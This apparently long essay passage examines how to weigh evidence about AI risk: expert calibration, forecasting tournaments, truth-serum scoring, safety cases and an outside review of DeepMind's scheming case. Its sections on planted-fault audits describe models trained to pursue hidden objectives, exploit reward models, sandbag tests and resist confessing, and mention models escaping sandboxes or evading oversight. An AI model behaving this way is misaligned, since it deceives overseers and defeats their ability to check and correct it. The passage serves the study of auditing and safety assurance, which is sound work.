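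Colson and Cooke also object to how some critics ran their tests. These critics removed one seed question at a time, calculated the experts' weights from the rest, and then predicted the missing answer. This is unfair, as a coin example shows. If one expert gives heads a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.2, they deserve equal weight after equal numbers of heads and tails, and their combined forecast is 0.5. If the examiner removes a tail, the remaining tosses favour the expert who expects heads by four to one. The combined probability of tails then drops to 0.32, and the examiner uses it to predict the removed tail. Removing a head likewise lowers the combined probability of heads to 0.32.

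Adding more seed questions won't necessarily help if the questions are related. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, discusses a study of political violence in which eight of the 21 seed questions asked for the number of terrorist attacks in 2016, each in a different region. An unforeseen worldwide surge would push all eight answers into the same band, so one surprise would give a well-calibrated expert a very poor score. Calleo estimates that the 21 questions held about as much information as 11 independent ones. If the underlying correlation between every pair of questions is at least 0.25, no number of questions can provide more information than about 15 independent ones.

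This weakens the evidence against only some of the low-scoring experts. Across 45 published studies, 75% of the 453 experts had calibration scores below 0.05, and 53% would still score that low if the effective number of questions in every study were halved. Most experts in these studies were overconfident or biased even about their own fields, so an outsider shouldn't assume that an untested AI expert's 90% range has close to a 90% chance of containing the true value.

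### What would seed questions for AI risk look like?

Before Anthropic published its results for Mythos 5.2, an examiner could have asked assessors to predict how often the model would leave its sandbox in the company's tests, then checked their answers within days. Similar questions could cover the results of biology trials or the number of serious flaws a model finds in a given program. The questions would need to vary in subject, or one surprise about the pace of progress would make the predictions wrong on all of them, as in Calleo's example.

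A good score would be decent evidence of how well someone judges test results. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, it would be weaker evidence of how well they predict a model's behaviour on a hospital's network, where the cues differ and failures may go unnoticed, and very weak evidence of how well they judge the risks of superintelligence. The split-sample studies show only that skill carries over from some seed questions to others. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that the early studies tested the weights on the same questions used to set them.

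People who model AI risk already rely on expert estimates without much of this testing. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) breaks the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance of success and the damage. Experts estimate these quantities, discuss them and revise their estimates, and language models serve as extra estimators because few people know both AI and the relevant field. The paper acknowledges that there is little data on actual harm to validate the results against. A workshop report, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), also lists calibration against ground truth as unresolved, and adds that groups of human experts disagree with each other.

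Language models could answer far more seed questions than a virologist has time for. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applies Cooke's weights to a panel of language models and finds that seed questions help to identify unreliable ones. An examiner would have to make sure that the models hadn't seen the answers in training. A thousand seed questions would measure a model's calibration on those questions very precisely, but they wouldn't make it any clearer whether the model is as well calibrated on the real question.

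### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute began the largest attempt to connect near-term accuracy with views on catastrophe. It recruited 80 superforecasters, who had excellent records on questions that resolve within about two years, and 89 experts, mostly in fields related to existential risk. From June to October, they made forecasts and tried to persuade each other, with rewards for accuracy and good arguments.

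According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100, defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Few participants changed their minds after months of argument. The groups disagreed most about AI, for which the median estimates of extinction risk were about 3% among experts and 0.4% among superforecasters.

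Neither group was a random sample. One reader of the announcement points out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suggests that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. Another reader quotes the finding that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The gap between the groups may therefore partly reflect who chose to take part and who stayed.

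By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and that both did much better than educated members of the public. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the algorithm that extended the trend.

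Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. Here are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

| AI milestone | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
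| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

One mistake about how fast language models would improve could explain all four misses. Counted as a single surprise, the misses favour the experts by a factor of perhaps two to four, and only on the speed of progress. Multiplying the ratios would give about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but that would be valid only if the milestones were independent. The experts also had no overall advantage across the 38 questions, which covered topics including renewable energy, carbon capture and nuclear weapons.

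The institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of each long-term risk, and none was statistically significant. This doesn't rule out a real relationship, because thirty-eight questions measure individual skill only roughly, and noise pulls a correlation towards zero. If luck caused three quarters of the variation in accuracy scores, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as about 0.2. Another reader of the announcement notes that several forecasters and groups with strong records elsewhere give higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster, but these are a few cases that the reader happened to notice.

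A deeper reason to expect little from the comparison is that the institute found surprisingly high agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators between the participants who were most and least worried about AI. If both groups expect much the same events by 2030, those events can't do much to show which group is right about 2100.

The success of the no-change algorithm makes this worse. It did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that moved slowly. The same algorithm would put the probability of human extinction at zero every year, and would be right every year until extinction happened. In Kahneman and Klein's terms, the short-run questions came from a fairly regular environment, and the dispute about AI is over whether that regularity will last. More questions will resolve in 2030, which should at least show whether the people who are accurate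 over two or three years are also accurate over eight.

### Rewards that need no outcome

Dražen Prelec's *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004) describes a way to score answers that nobody can ever check. Each person answers a question and also predicts what share of people will choose each answer. Let *x*ₖ be the actual share who choose answer *k*, and *y*ₖ the geometric mean of the predicted shares. Someone who chooses *k* and predicts shares *q*ⱼ receives

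ln(*x*ₖ / *y*ₖ) + *α* Σ *x*ⱼ ln(*q*ⱼ / *x*ⱼ)

The first part rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. The rest penalises bad predictions, and *α* sets the weight of that penalty.

Suppose 100 specialists read a developer's safety case and say whether it has a serious flaw. Everyone predicts that 20% will say yes, but 30% do. Those who said yes score ln(0.30/0.20), or 0.41, and those who said no score ln(0.70/0.80), or −0.13. With *α* at 1, everyone also loses 0.03 for the prediction, so the totals are 0.38 and −0.16.

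This can reward honesty because people treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. A specialist who has found a flaw will expect a larger share of the group to have found one than her colleagues will, so she should expect "yes" answers to be more common than the average prediction. Prelec proved that answering honestly is then everyone's best choice if the others are honest too, the group is large and everyone starts from the same background beliefs. That last assumption is doubtful for AI risk, where people start from very different beliefs.

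Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec tried the method in a 2012 survey of more than 2,000 psychologists about questionable research practices. They told some participants that truthful answers would earn more for a charity under Prelec's scoring. In that group, 1.7% admitted to falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of the others. The increase suggests greater honesty, but telling participants that the score could detect the truth might have had the same effect with any formula. Even if the scoring does make experts more honest, their assessments can still be wrong.

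In 2017, Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy used the same idea to look for correct answers. Many people wrongly believe that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Those who know it is Harrisburg also know that others will get it wrong, so more people choose Harrisburg than the group predicts, even though it remains the minority answer. Choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer produced about 21% fewer errors than choosing the majority answer, across several kinds of question.

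In the safety-case example, this method would side with the 30 specialists who saw a flaw. That would be sensible if they had noticed something the other 70 missed, such as a gap in a classifier's coverage, but not if they belonged to a school of thought that sees flaws everywhere and whose size the others had underestimated. The method worked for Harrisburg because some people knew the answer. On whether humanity would keep control of superintelligence, a minority that is larger than people expected may or may not have better arguments.

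Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock proposed a simpler reward in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021). They divide forecasters into two groups and score each person on how closely they predict the other group's median. With a squared penalty, a forecast *f* earns −(*f* − *m*)², where *m* is that median. If the other group is skilled and trying to be accurate, and nobody can coordinate, the truth is everyone's natural target.

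But someone who disagrees with the other group has a reason to hide it. Say a forecaster thinks the chance of extinction from AI is 4% and expects the other group's median to be 1%. She would be penalized nine squared percentage points for reporting 4% and nothing for reporting 1%. If she had private evidence for the higher number, perhaps from work inside an AI company, the reward would give her an incentive to leave it out.

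Karger and his co-authors first tested the method on questions with known answers, where it produced forecasts about as accurate as rewards based on outcomes did. They also asked two teams to estimate how different policies would affect deaths from COVID-19, and the teams reached similar estimates. This is weaker evidence, because the teams were trying to agree. The result on answerable questions is stronger evidence, but it doesn't transfer easily to questions about extinction. Forecasters who can all consult the same informative data can match one another well by aiming for the truth, but without such data it is easier to aim for a published median. The tournament's figures of 1% and 6% are now public, so people in a new round could look them up, expect others to do the same and report something close without thinking about AI.

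Organisers could reduce this problem by using new questions, keeping earlier medians private or paying for evidence that changes other people's minds. The tournament rewarded persuasive reasons as well as predictions of other participants' forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the best predictors of others' views gave lower estimates of every catastrophic risk. This may be because better judges see less danger. It could also happen if everyone assumes that others think somewhat as they do, since participants close to the typical view would then predict it best even if it were wrong.

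### Planted faults

An examiner can create ground truth by planting a fault in a system and asking other people to find it. Software engineers have used a version of this since the 1970s to estimate how many bugs remain in a program. If an examiner plants *S* bugs, and testers find *s* of them along with *n* natural ones, the estimated total number of natural bugs is *nS*/*s*. Testers who find 15 of 20 planted bugs and six natural ones have probably missed about two natural ones. The estimate depends on natural bugs being as easy to find as planted ones.

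The same method works on reviewers. Fiona Godlee and colleagues (1998) put eight weaknesses into a medical paper and sent it to 420 reviewers for the *British Medical Journal*. The 221 who replied found an average of two. To judge how far to trust an expert's endorsement of a risk report, someone could plant a few false premises in a copy and count how many the expert catches.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether investigators could find a flaw deliberately trained into an AI model. They trained the model to exploit quirks in reward models, the programs that grade answers during training, to get high marks. One supposed quirk was extra credit for recipes containing chocolate. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the hidden objective. The fourth failed; it could only send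 the model prompts and had no access to its weights or training data.

This is encouraging, but four teams are a small sample. Even if the three with full access are typical, three successes out of three rule out only a true success rate below about 37% at the usual 5% significance level. The exercise is also better evidence about the value of access than about any one team.

Automated auditors make larger samples possible. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, which Anthropic researchers published in July 2025, an agent working alone identified the same hidden objective in 13% of its attempts. Pooling the findings of many attempts raised this to 42%. At these rates, a clean audit is only weak evidence that a model has no hidden objective. An outsider who sees a 20% chance that a model has one should, after a clean audit, lower that estimate to about 18% if the auditor catches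 13% of hidden objectives, to 13% if it catches 42%, and to 2% if it catches 90%.

Auditors have done worse in other exercises. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (December 2025), researchers led by the UK AI Security Institute trained several models to underperform deliberately on some tests and mixed them with honest ones. The auditors couldn't reliably tell the two apart. Including honest models was a good idea because real auditors have to know when to stop looking, whereas auditors who know that something is wrong will keep looking until they find it.

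*AuditBench* (2026), by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, covers 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country. Auditors' success at finding the behaviour depended heavily on how it had been planted. It was easier to find in models trained on documents describing it than in models trained on examples of it, and extra training against confessing made it harder to find. Some tools that worked well on their own did not help an auditing agent. A single success rate for auditing therefore means little without knowing what behaviour was planted, how the model was trained and which tools were used.

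This variation makes it less likely that results from planted faults will apply to accidental ones. If changing the training method alters how often auditors catch a fault, a fault that arises by accident could be harder or easier to find than any that researchers have planted. Accidental faults might be vaguer, since nobody designed them to be described in one sentence. A very capable model might also realize it was being audited, which most of the models with planted faults had no ability or reason to do.

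Still, planted faults come closer than the other substitutes to meeting Kahneman and Klein's conditions. Auditors can practise on dozens of models, learn the answer after each and find out which cues misled them. Researchers can also measure part of the transfer problem by training auditors on one kind of planted fault and testing them on another. If the auditors did much worse on the second kind, that would be a reason not to rely on them to find faults that nobody planted. The hospital administrator could run a small version of this test by leaving fake credentials in the isolated copy of her software and checking whether her staff notice when Mythos 5.2 uses them.

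### Testing one step at a time

Assessors don't have to be equally good at every part of an estimate, and an examiner can test them on the parts separately. Two people might estimate the risk of an AI takeover by multiplying three probabilities: that developers build a sufficiently capable system, that the system has dangerous aims nobody notices, and that people then fail to contain it. Both give 50% for the capability and 20% for the unnoticed aims. One gives 50% for the failure to contain it and the other gives 0.5%, so their overall estimates are 5% and 0.05%.

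Seed questions and near-term forecasts could test the assessors' judgement about capability, and audits with planted faults could test some of their beliefs about noticing dangerous aims. But the hundredfold disagreement comes entirely from containment, and the available tests of containment involve systems that people can already contain. Excellent scores on the other two steps would therefore give an outsider little reason to prefer either total. To choose between them, she would have to examine each assessor's arguments about containment.

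## What makes an argument about risk acceptable, and how strong must it be?

Two assessors who disagree about whether people could contain a dangerous AI system may each write several pages defending their estimate. Ordinary prose mixes evidence, assumptions and inference, so an outsider can struggle to see where the assessors disagree. A safety case has to keep the three separate.

### Claims, argument, evidence and defeaters

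*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) works through part of a hypothetical case that a model poses no unacceptable risk of misuse for cyberattacks. One claim is that the developer could detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. Three smaller claims support it: monitoring detects the attack within a day, the developer then updates its safety case, and staff take the model offline within a day of learning that the case no longer holds. The argument works only if these steps follow each other without delay, so the paper adds that as a separate claim. Evidence, such as a successful test of the emergency shutdown, supports the lowest-level claims.

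When a case depends on something that can't be measured, it sometimes uses something measurable as a substitute. Nobody knows how much damage an unfamiliar AI-assisted attack would do in a week, so the example relies on the claim that no new type of attack has ever done more than $1 billion of damage in the week after its detection. This is a weak point, because the worry is that AI-assisted attacks might be worse than earlier ones.

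Reviewers look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt some part of the case. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false. For example, attackers have sometimes exploited software flaws for long periods before anyone noticed, so monitoring probably doesn't catch everything within a day. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence itself, such as the possibility that someone recorded the shutdown test incorrectly. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, even if the evidence is accurate. For example, staff who shut a model down in a drill might hesitate when a real shutdown would cost the company a lot of money.

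Barrett, Fox and colleagues use Assurance 2.0, a method developed by the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. Under its rules, an unanswered defeater removes the support for the claim it targets and for every claim that depends on it. One serious unanswered doubt about the shutdown drill therefore leaves "no unacceptable risk" unsupported. The developer can respond by changing the system or the argument. If only a minor doubt remains, the developer can list it as a residual risk and explain why it is acceptable.

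Developers usually want their own case to succeed. Barrett, Fox and colleagues compare them to defence lawyers, who may argue for one side because a prosecutor argues for the other. They recommend challengers from within the team, elsewhere in the company and outside it, and cite an external review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. But a trial also has a judge, and an AI developer that both writes the case and decides whether to release the model has no independent decision-maker in that role.

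They leave open whether answering a defeater should raise confidence in a case or only restore it to its earlier level. The answer probably depends on what the reader expected. Someone who had already allowed for undiscovered problems should become slightly more confident when one proves harmless. But if reviewers find ten serious doubts in a week, there are probably more, and the reader may reasonably end up less confident even if the developer answers all ten.

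### Why confidence is hard to combine

Suppose an argument needs ten claims to be true and a reader gives each a 95% chance. If the claims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If the claims are either all true or all false, it is 95%. The chance is lowest, at 50%, if no two claims can be false at once, because the ten 5% chances of being false then add up.

Assurance 2.0 allows overall confidence to be calculated by either multiplying the confidences in the components or adding the doubts. Adding the doubts gives a safe lower limit on overall confidence however the doubts depend on each other, but it is exact only when no two doubts can be true at once. Barrett, Fox and colleagues mistakenly write that it is exact when the doubts are independent. By either method, their fragment of seven components needs about 99.3% confidence in each to reach 95% overall.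 A case with a hundred components would need about 99.95% in each.

Nobody can reliably judge whether executives are 99.3% or 98% likely to follow a shutdown protocol. Barrett, Fox and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work on safety cases, of whom 13 viewed quantifying confidence negatively and one viewed it positively. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves say the absolute numbers mean little. They would use the numbers to compare versions of an argument or to decide which part needs more work, and that seems like the right use.

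Separate arguments for the same conclusion have the opposite effect, because only one of them has to be sound. If two arguments each have a 10% chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1%. But if both assume that the model performed as well as it could in tests, and 5 percentage points of each argument's 10% come from the chance that this assumption is false, the chance that both fail is about 5.3%, even if their other flaws are independent. A third argument with the same assumption lowers this only to 5.0%, so the developer would do better to investigate the assumption.

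The same is true of evidence. If a reader has already seen evidence *E*₁ for a claim *C*, further evidence *E*₂ changes the probability of the claim by

P(*C* | *E*₁, *E*₂) / P(*C* | *E*₁) = P(*E*₂ | *C*, *E*₁) / P(*E*₂ | *E*₁)

If a reader already thinks a second test is 90% likely to come out clean, a clean result can multiply their probability for the claim by at most 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Surprising evidence can raise it much more. A developer who wants to convince sceptics should therefore run tests that they expect the model to fail.

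Developers can also gain confidence by making weaker claims. It is very hard to show that a model poses no cyber risk, but easier to show that it has less than a 1% chance of causing more than $1 billion of damage in a year. The weaker claim is also more useful for weighing costs and benefits, because it includes an amount and a probability.

### A panel of fifty language models

To estimate confidence in a way others could repeat, Barrett, Fox and colleagues adapted the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. They used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, as the experts and assigned them 40 roles, such as macroeconomist and technology futurist. They ran up to five rounds per question, stopping early if the standard deviation of the answers fell below 10 percentage points. The final estimate gave more weight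 to copies whose answers had varied less between rounds.

The researchers checked the method by giving the panel 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. All were posted after the model's training data ended, and their answers were known by the time of the study. The panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus forecasters, who gave more extreme probabilities and could use later news.

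The panel then estimated how likely each of eight defeaters to a cyber-misuse case was to hold. Seven of the estimates were between 62% and 73%, including 69% for the worry that serious attacks may stay undisclosed and 67% for the worry that developers have incentives not to shut a model down. The panel gave only 19% to the eighth, that models might scheme to get around fine-tuning. When Barrett, Fox and colleagues repeated the procedure ten times, the standard deviations were only 4 to 7 points.

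This shows that the procedure gives similar answers each time, but those answers could still be wrong. Fifty copies of one model share most of their mistakes, whatever job titles they are given. If their errors had a correlation of 0.9, all fifty would provide about as much information as 1.1 independent experts. The weights also favour a copy that repeats a wrong answer over one that revises its answer for a good reason, whereas Cooke's weights depend on getting seed questions right. It is also unclear what would have to happen for "cyber risks may outpace monitoring", which the panel rated at 71%, to count as true, whereas Metaculus questions have clear answers.

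Taken literally, the estimates mean that the case probably fails. One defeater has a 73% chance of holding, so the chance that none of the eight holds is at most 27%, or about 0.03% if they are independent. Barrett, Fox and colleagues expect that further work would remove or reduce most of these doubts. They suggest deciding which doubts to address first based on the estimates, the damage each doubt would do to the case, and the effort needed to resolve it. An approximate ranking might be enough for that.

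### Tests for a persuasive argument

A person can approve a logically valid safety case that they hardly understand, especially if a language model helped to write it. Barrett and colleagues therefore propose tests based on the philosopher Catherine Elgin's account of understanding.

They check whether the argument is internally coherent, meaning that it is valid, survives challenges and uses its terms consistently. They also check whether it is based on evidence. High confidence in a claim doesn't show this, because a reader who is 95% sure after seeing the evidence may have been 94% sure before.

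Every argument about a complicated system also contains simplifications that are false. Engineers treat surfaces as frictionless, and know roughly how large the error is. Elgin calls a simplification a "felicitous falsehood" if it is true enough for the purpose and helps people understand the subject. The assumption that an AI model is like a supervised employee may be true enough for deciding which files it can open, but it could be badly wrong for deciding how often to check its work, since a model can produce more in an hour than a supervisor can read in a day.

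An argument is externally coherent if it agrees with what people know from other sources or includes a good explanation of any disagreement. Barrett and colleagues applied this idea to a draft safety case for RobotCorp, an imaginary company that wants an AI coding agent to write software for robots that work beside people. When they compared the draft with British government guidance on insider threats, they noticed dangers they had missed, such as the AI influencing employees or helping a malicious one get access to restricted systems.

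An argument can also be coherent because its authors suppressed whatever didn't fit, which Barrett and colleagues call pathological coherence. They suggest asking whether the authors excluded awkward facts, smoothed over dissent, or drew the system's boundaries so narrowly that the problems fell outside. The radiation geneticists of 1956 would have failed the question about dissent. This may be the most useful of the tests for an outsider, but authors are badly placed to apply it to their own arguments. The RobotCorp team, for example, wrote its own case and recorded that it had found no pathological coherence in it.

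### The trial on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Barrett and colleagues also applied their method to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that superintelligence built with current techniques would kill everyone. Their reconstruction includes the claim that humanity would get no second attempt, along with three sub-claims: current techniques can produce superintelligence, the result would not be aligned with human survival, and it would overpower human oversight.

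All four sub-claims have to be true, so doubt compounds for people who predict catastrophe just as it does for those who predict safety. Someone who gives each sub-claim 80%, assuming that the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument 41%. Being 95% sure of the conclusion requires nearly 99% confidence in each. These figures aren't upper limits on the total risk from AI, since a catastrophe might happen in other ways. Barrett and colleagues point out that the book's framing leaves out catastrophes caused by less capable systems, for example through malicious use.

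Barrett and colleagues also separate Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction from their policy proposal, an international treaty against building superintelligence. The proposal requires two further claims: that a treaty is the best way to prevent the catastrophe, and that governments must adopt it now. Barrett and colleagues find much less argument for these claims in the book.

The trial also examined some of the book's simplifications. Barrett and colleagues judged it true enough of the past that AI capability grows with computing power and data, but they question whether this will continue up to superintelligence. They also judged it true enough that people should model AI systems trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards success at tasks, as seeking power, although many critics of the book would dispute this.

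The trial was only a sketch. Barrett and colleagues listed examples of evidence but didn't weigh them, and they report no search for pathological coherence. They also ran out of time to write a personal understanding statement, in which a decision-maker sets out what she understands, what she takes on trust and whether any gaps matter to the decision. For RobotCorp, they devised tests of a decision-maker's understanding, such as asking her to explain the case in her own words and predict what would follow if some of the evidence failed, but they didn't check whether these tests work.

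Yudkowsky and Soares expect a misaligned superintelligence to hide its aims, in which case its good behaviour would be no reason to trust it. They may well be right, but this makes their prediction hard to challenge with anything people could observe in time. Developers can protect a reassuring case in the same way by blaming every bad test result on an unrealistic test. An outsider should ask anyone making either kind of case what result would have made them less confident.

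Barrett and colleagues say that their method was helpful even for an argument this uncertain, because it made assumptions explicit. That doesn't establish whether it helps people tell good arguments from bad ones. To test this, researchers could plant flaws in arguments and see whether teams that use the method find more of them than teams that simply read carefully.

### An outside review of Google DeepMind's scheming case

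In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming when the company used it internally. To cause such harm, the model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic knowledge of itself and its circumstances (situational awareness). They used tests to argue that it lacked at least one of these.

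In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) reviewed the argument from outside the company. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They praised the case as unusually explicit about its structure and weaknesses, but also found many problems with it.

The reviewers' strongest objection is to the premise that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. DeepMind inferred from this premise that an AI would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers found only a short analogy supporting the premise, and they offered two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, causing losses estimated at $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software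 that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

DeepMind hadn't defined severe harm, so the reviewers adopted their own thresholds, including losses above $1 billion. Knight Capital's losses were well below that, which makes it a weaker example than it seems. Both cases were also accidents, while the safety case is about deliberate harm. But CrowdStrike is enough to support the argument, because if a single mistaken change can pass ordinary checks and cost billions, a deliberate change that looks like a mistake might too.

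The reviewers also found that DeepMind's tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't reliably show top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind designed, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacks such stealth in deployment. They reached a similar verdict on situational awareness. They chose not to quantify this support because the necessary probabilities were too subjective and the tests overlapped.

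The two lines of defence in DeepMind's argument may not be independent. The model would be harmless if it lacked either ability, but the evidence for both defences comes from the same kind of test, and the reviewers found no proof that the model hadn't deliberately underperformed. If it had, both defences could fail together.

The reviewers also couldn't tell how widely the case applied, because "internal deployment" might mean use by a few researchers or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, who maintain products such as Search and Android. The reviewers considered the severity of the harm, people's exposure to it and how well people could control it, and concluded that the case had to be highly rigorous.

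Some of the reviewers' criticism may be too harsh. They judged the case as the basis for a deployment decision, though they couldn't establish whether DeepMind had used it that way or written it as exploratory research. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, and their review was only the first round of what could have been a longer exchange. Bloomfield, one of the reviewers, co-developed the method they applied, and several of their objections are that DeepMind's case departs from that method's rules. Readers who don't use the method can give those objections less weight than the CrowdStrike example.

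When Barrett and colleagues later tried to reuse DeepMind's case for RobotCorp, they found that it depended on DeepMind's own oversight, which customers don't get with the model. The case's limit on harm was also far too high for most customers. The hospital administrator considering Mythos 5.2 could have the same problem, since a loss that closed her hospital might be much too small to count as severe in a developer's safety case. Barrett and colleagues also doubt that developers can keep arguing for much longer that their most capable models can't scheme. They cite the stealth and awareness of OpenAI agents in a 2026 incident that affected the software platform Hugging Face.

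### When the argument itself may be wrong

What should a reader believe if a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion? Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, answer that one in a billion is only the chance if the report's argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*)

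Suppose the argument has a 0.1% chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% if it is flawed. The possibility of a flaw then adds 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, to the risk. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the figure in the report.

A 0.1% chance of a flaw is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers escape retraction. They say an argument can fail because of an inadequate theory, an inadequate model based on that theory, or an error in the calculations. If the theory, model and calculations each have a 99% chance of being right, the argument has only a 97% chance of being sound. Calculation errors can ruin even very careful work, as when NASA lost a Mars spacecraft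 in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

The formula's least certain input is the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. If this were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total would be about two in a billion. For example, a flawed proof that the Moon won't fall on London next week is no reason for Londoners to worry, because they have plenty of other reasons to believe it won't. People disagree sharply about how likely an AI catastrophe would be if the reassuring argument failed, so they can use the formula to identify which number they disagree about, but not to settle the dispute.

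Ord and colleagues argue that the chance of a flaw should raise a very low risk estimate, even though a flaw could also mean that the risk is lower than reported, because almost any other figure is higher than one in a billion. They add that the same reasoning lowers very high estimates. Suppose a reader thinks catastrophe is 99% likely if Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is sound and 10% likely if it isn't, and gives the argument a 70% chance of being sound. She should put the overall risk at about 72%. A small chance of a flaw makes little difference to a reported risk of around 10%.

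An independent second argument can help a lot. If it also gives a risk of one in a billion and has a 0.1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both arguments are flawed is one in a million, and the total risk falls to about two in a billion. But if a tenth of that 0.1% comes from an assumption the arguments share, the total risk is about one in ten million.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies this reasoning to courts that have to assess the danger of scientific experiments. It mentions a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is that reliable, so a judge would learn more by asking how likely the physicists were to have made a mistake.

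### How much evidence is enough?

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists must make value judgements when they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand more evidence to accept that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than to accept that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

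Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid deciding how much evidence is enough by reporting probabilities and leaving other people to decide what to accept. A scientist who reports a 5% probability has accepted the claim that the probability is 5%, and must have decided that there was enough evidence for it. This way of avoiding the decision works even less well for AI developers, who often accept a claim directly by reporting that a risk is "low" or that a model hasn't crossed a threshold.

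*Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who similarly thinks scientists should consider the consequences of error, just as everyone else does. Emergency rooms treat many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing a real one is so serious. Criminal courts accept the opposite error, letting some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones.

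In simple cases, a decision-maker can calculate how low a risk has to be before she can ignore it. Suppose a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a harm that costs *H*. The precaution is worth taking if the probability of the harm is above *C*/*H*. If the precaution would prevent only a fraction *e* of such harms, the threshold rises to *C*/(*eH*).

Suppose keeping Mythos 5.2 on an isolated copy of the hospital's software would cost the hospital administrator $50,000, and a serious breach would cost $10 million. If isolation would certainly prevent the breach, she should pay for it when the risk is above 0.5%. A safety case that puts the risk at 0.1% therefore seems to make isolation unnecessary. But if she thinks the case has a 5% chance of being unsound, and that the risk would then be 10%, Ord and colleagues' formula gives an overall risk of 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 10%, or about 0.6%, so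 she should pay for isolation.

If isolation would prevent only 80% of breaches, though, her threshold rises to 0.625%, and the precaution is not quite worth it. She can't know any of these numbers precisely enough to tell which case she is in. But the calculation still shows that the 5% matters far more than whether the risk in the safety case is 0.1% or 0.05%, so she should spend her time looking for flaws in the argument.

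A rough estimate is often enough. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) asks assessors for broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, where they lack the data for a precise probability. The administrator doesn't need to narrow an overall risk estimate of 0.01% to 0.1%, because the whole band is below both of her thresholds, but she would need to narrow an estimate of 0.1% to 1%.

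### Who has to prove what?

Price argues that the burden of proof should depend on how much harm each kind of error would do. If wrongly dismissing a risk could end in human extinction, people who want to dismiss it need a much stronger case than people who want to take it seriously. He therefore criticises a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden on the other side, because they think a government must justify restricting people's freedom.

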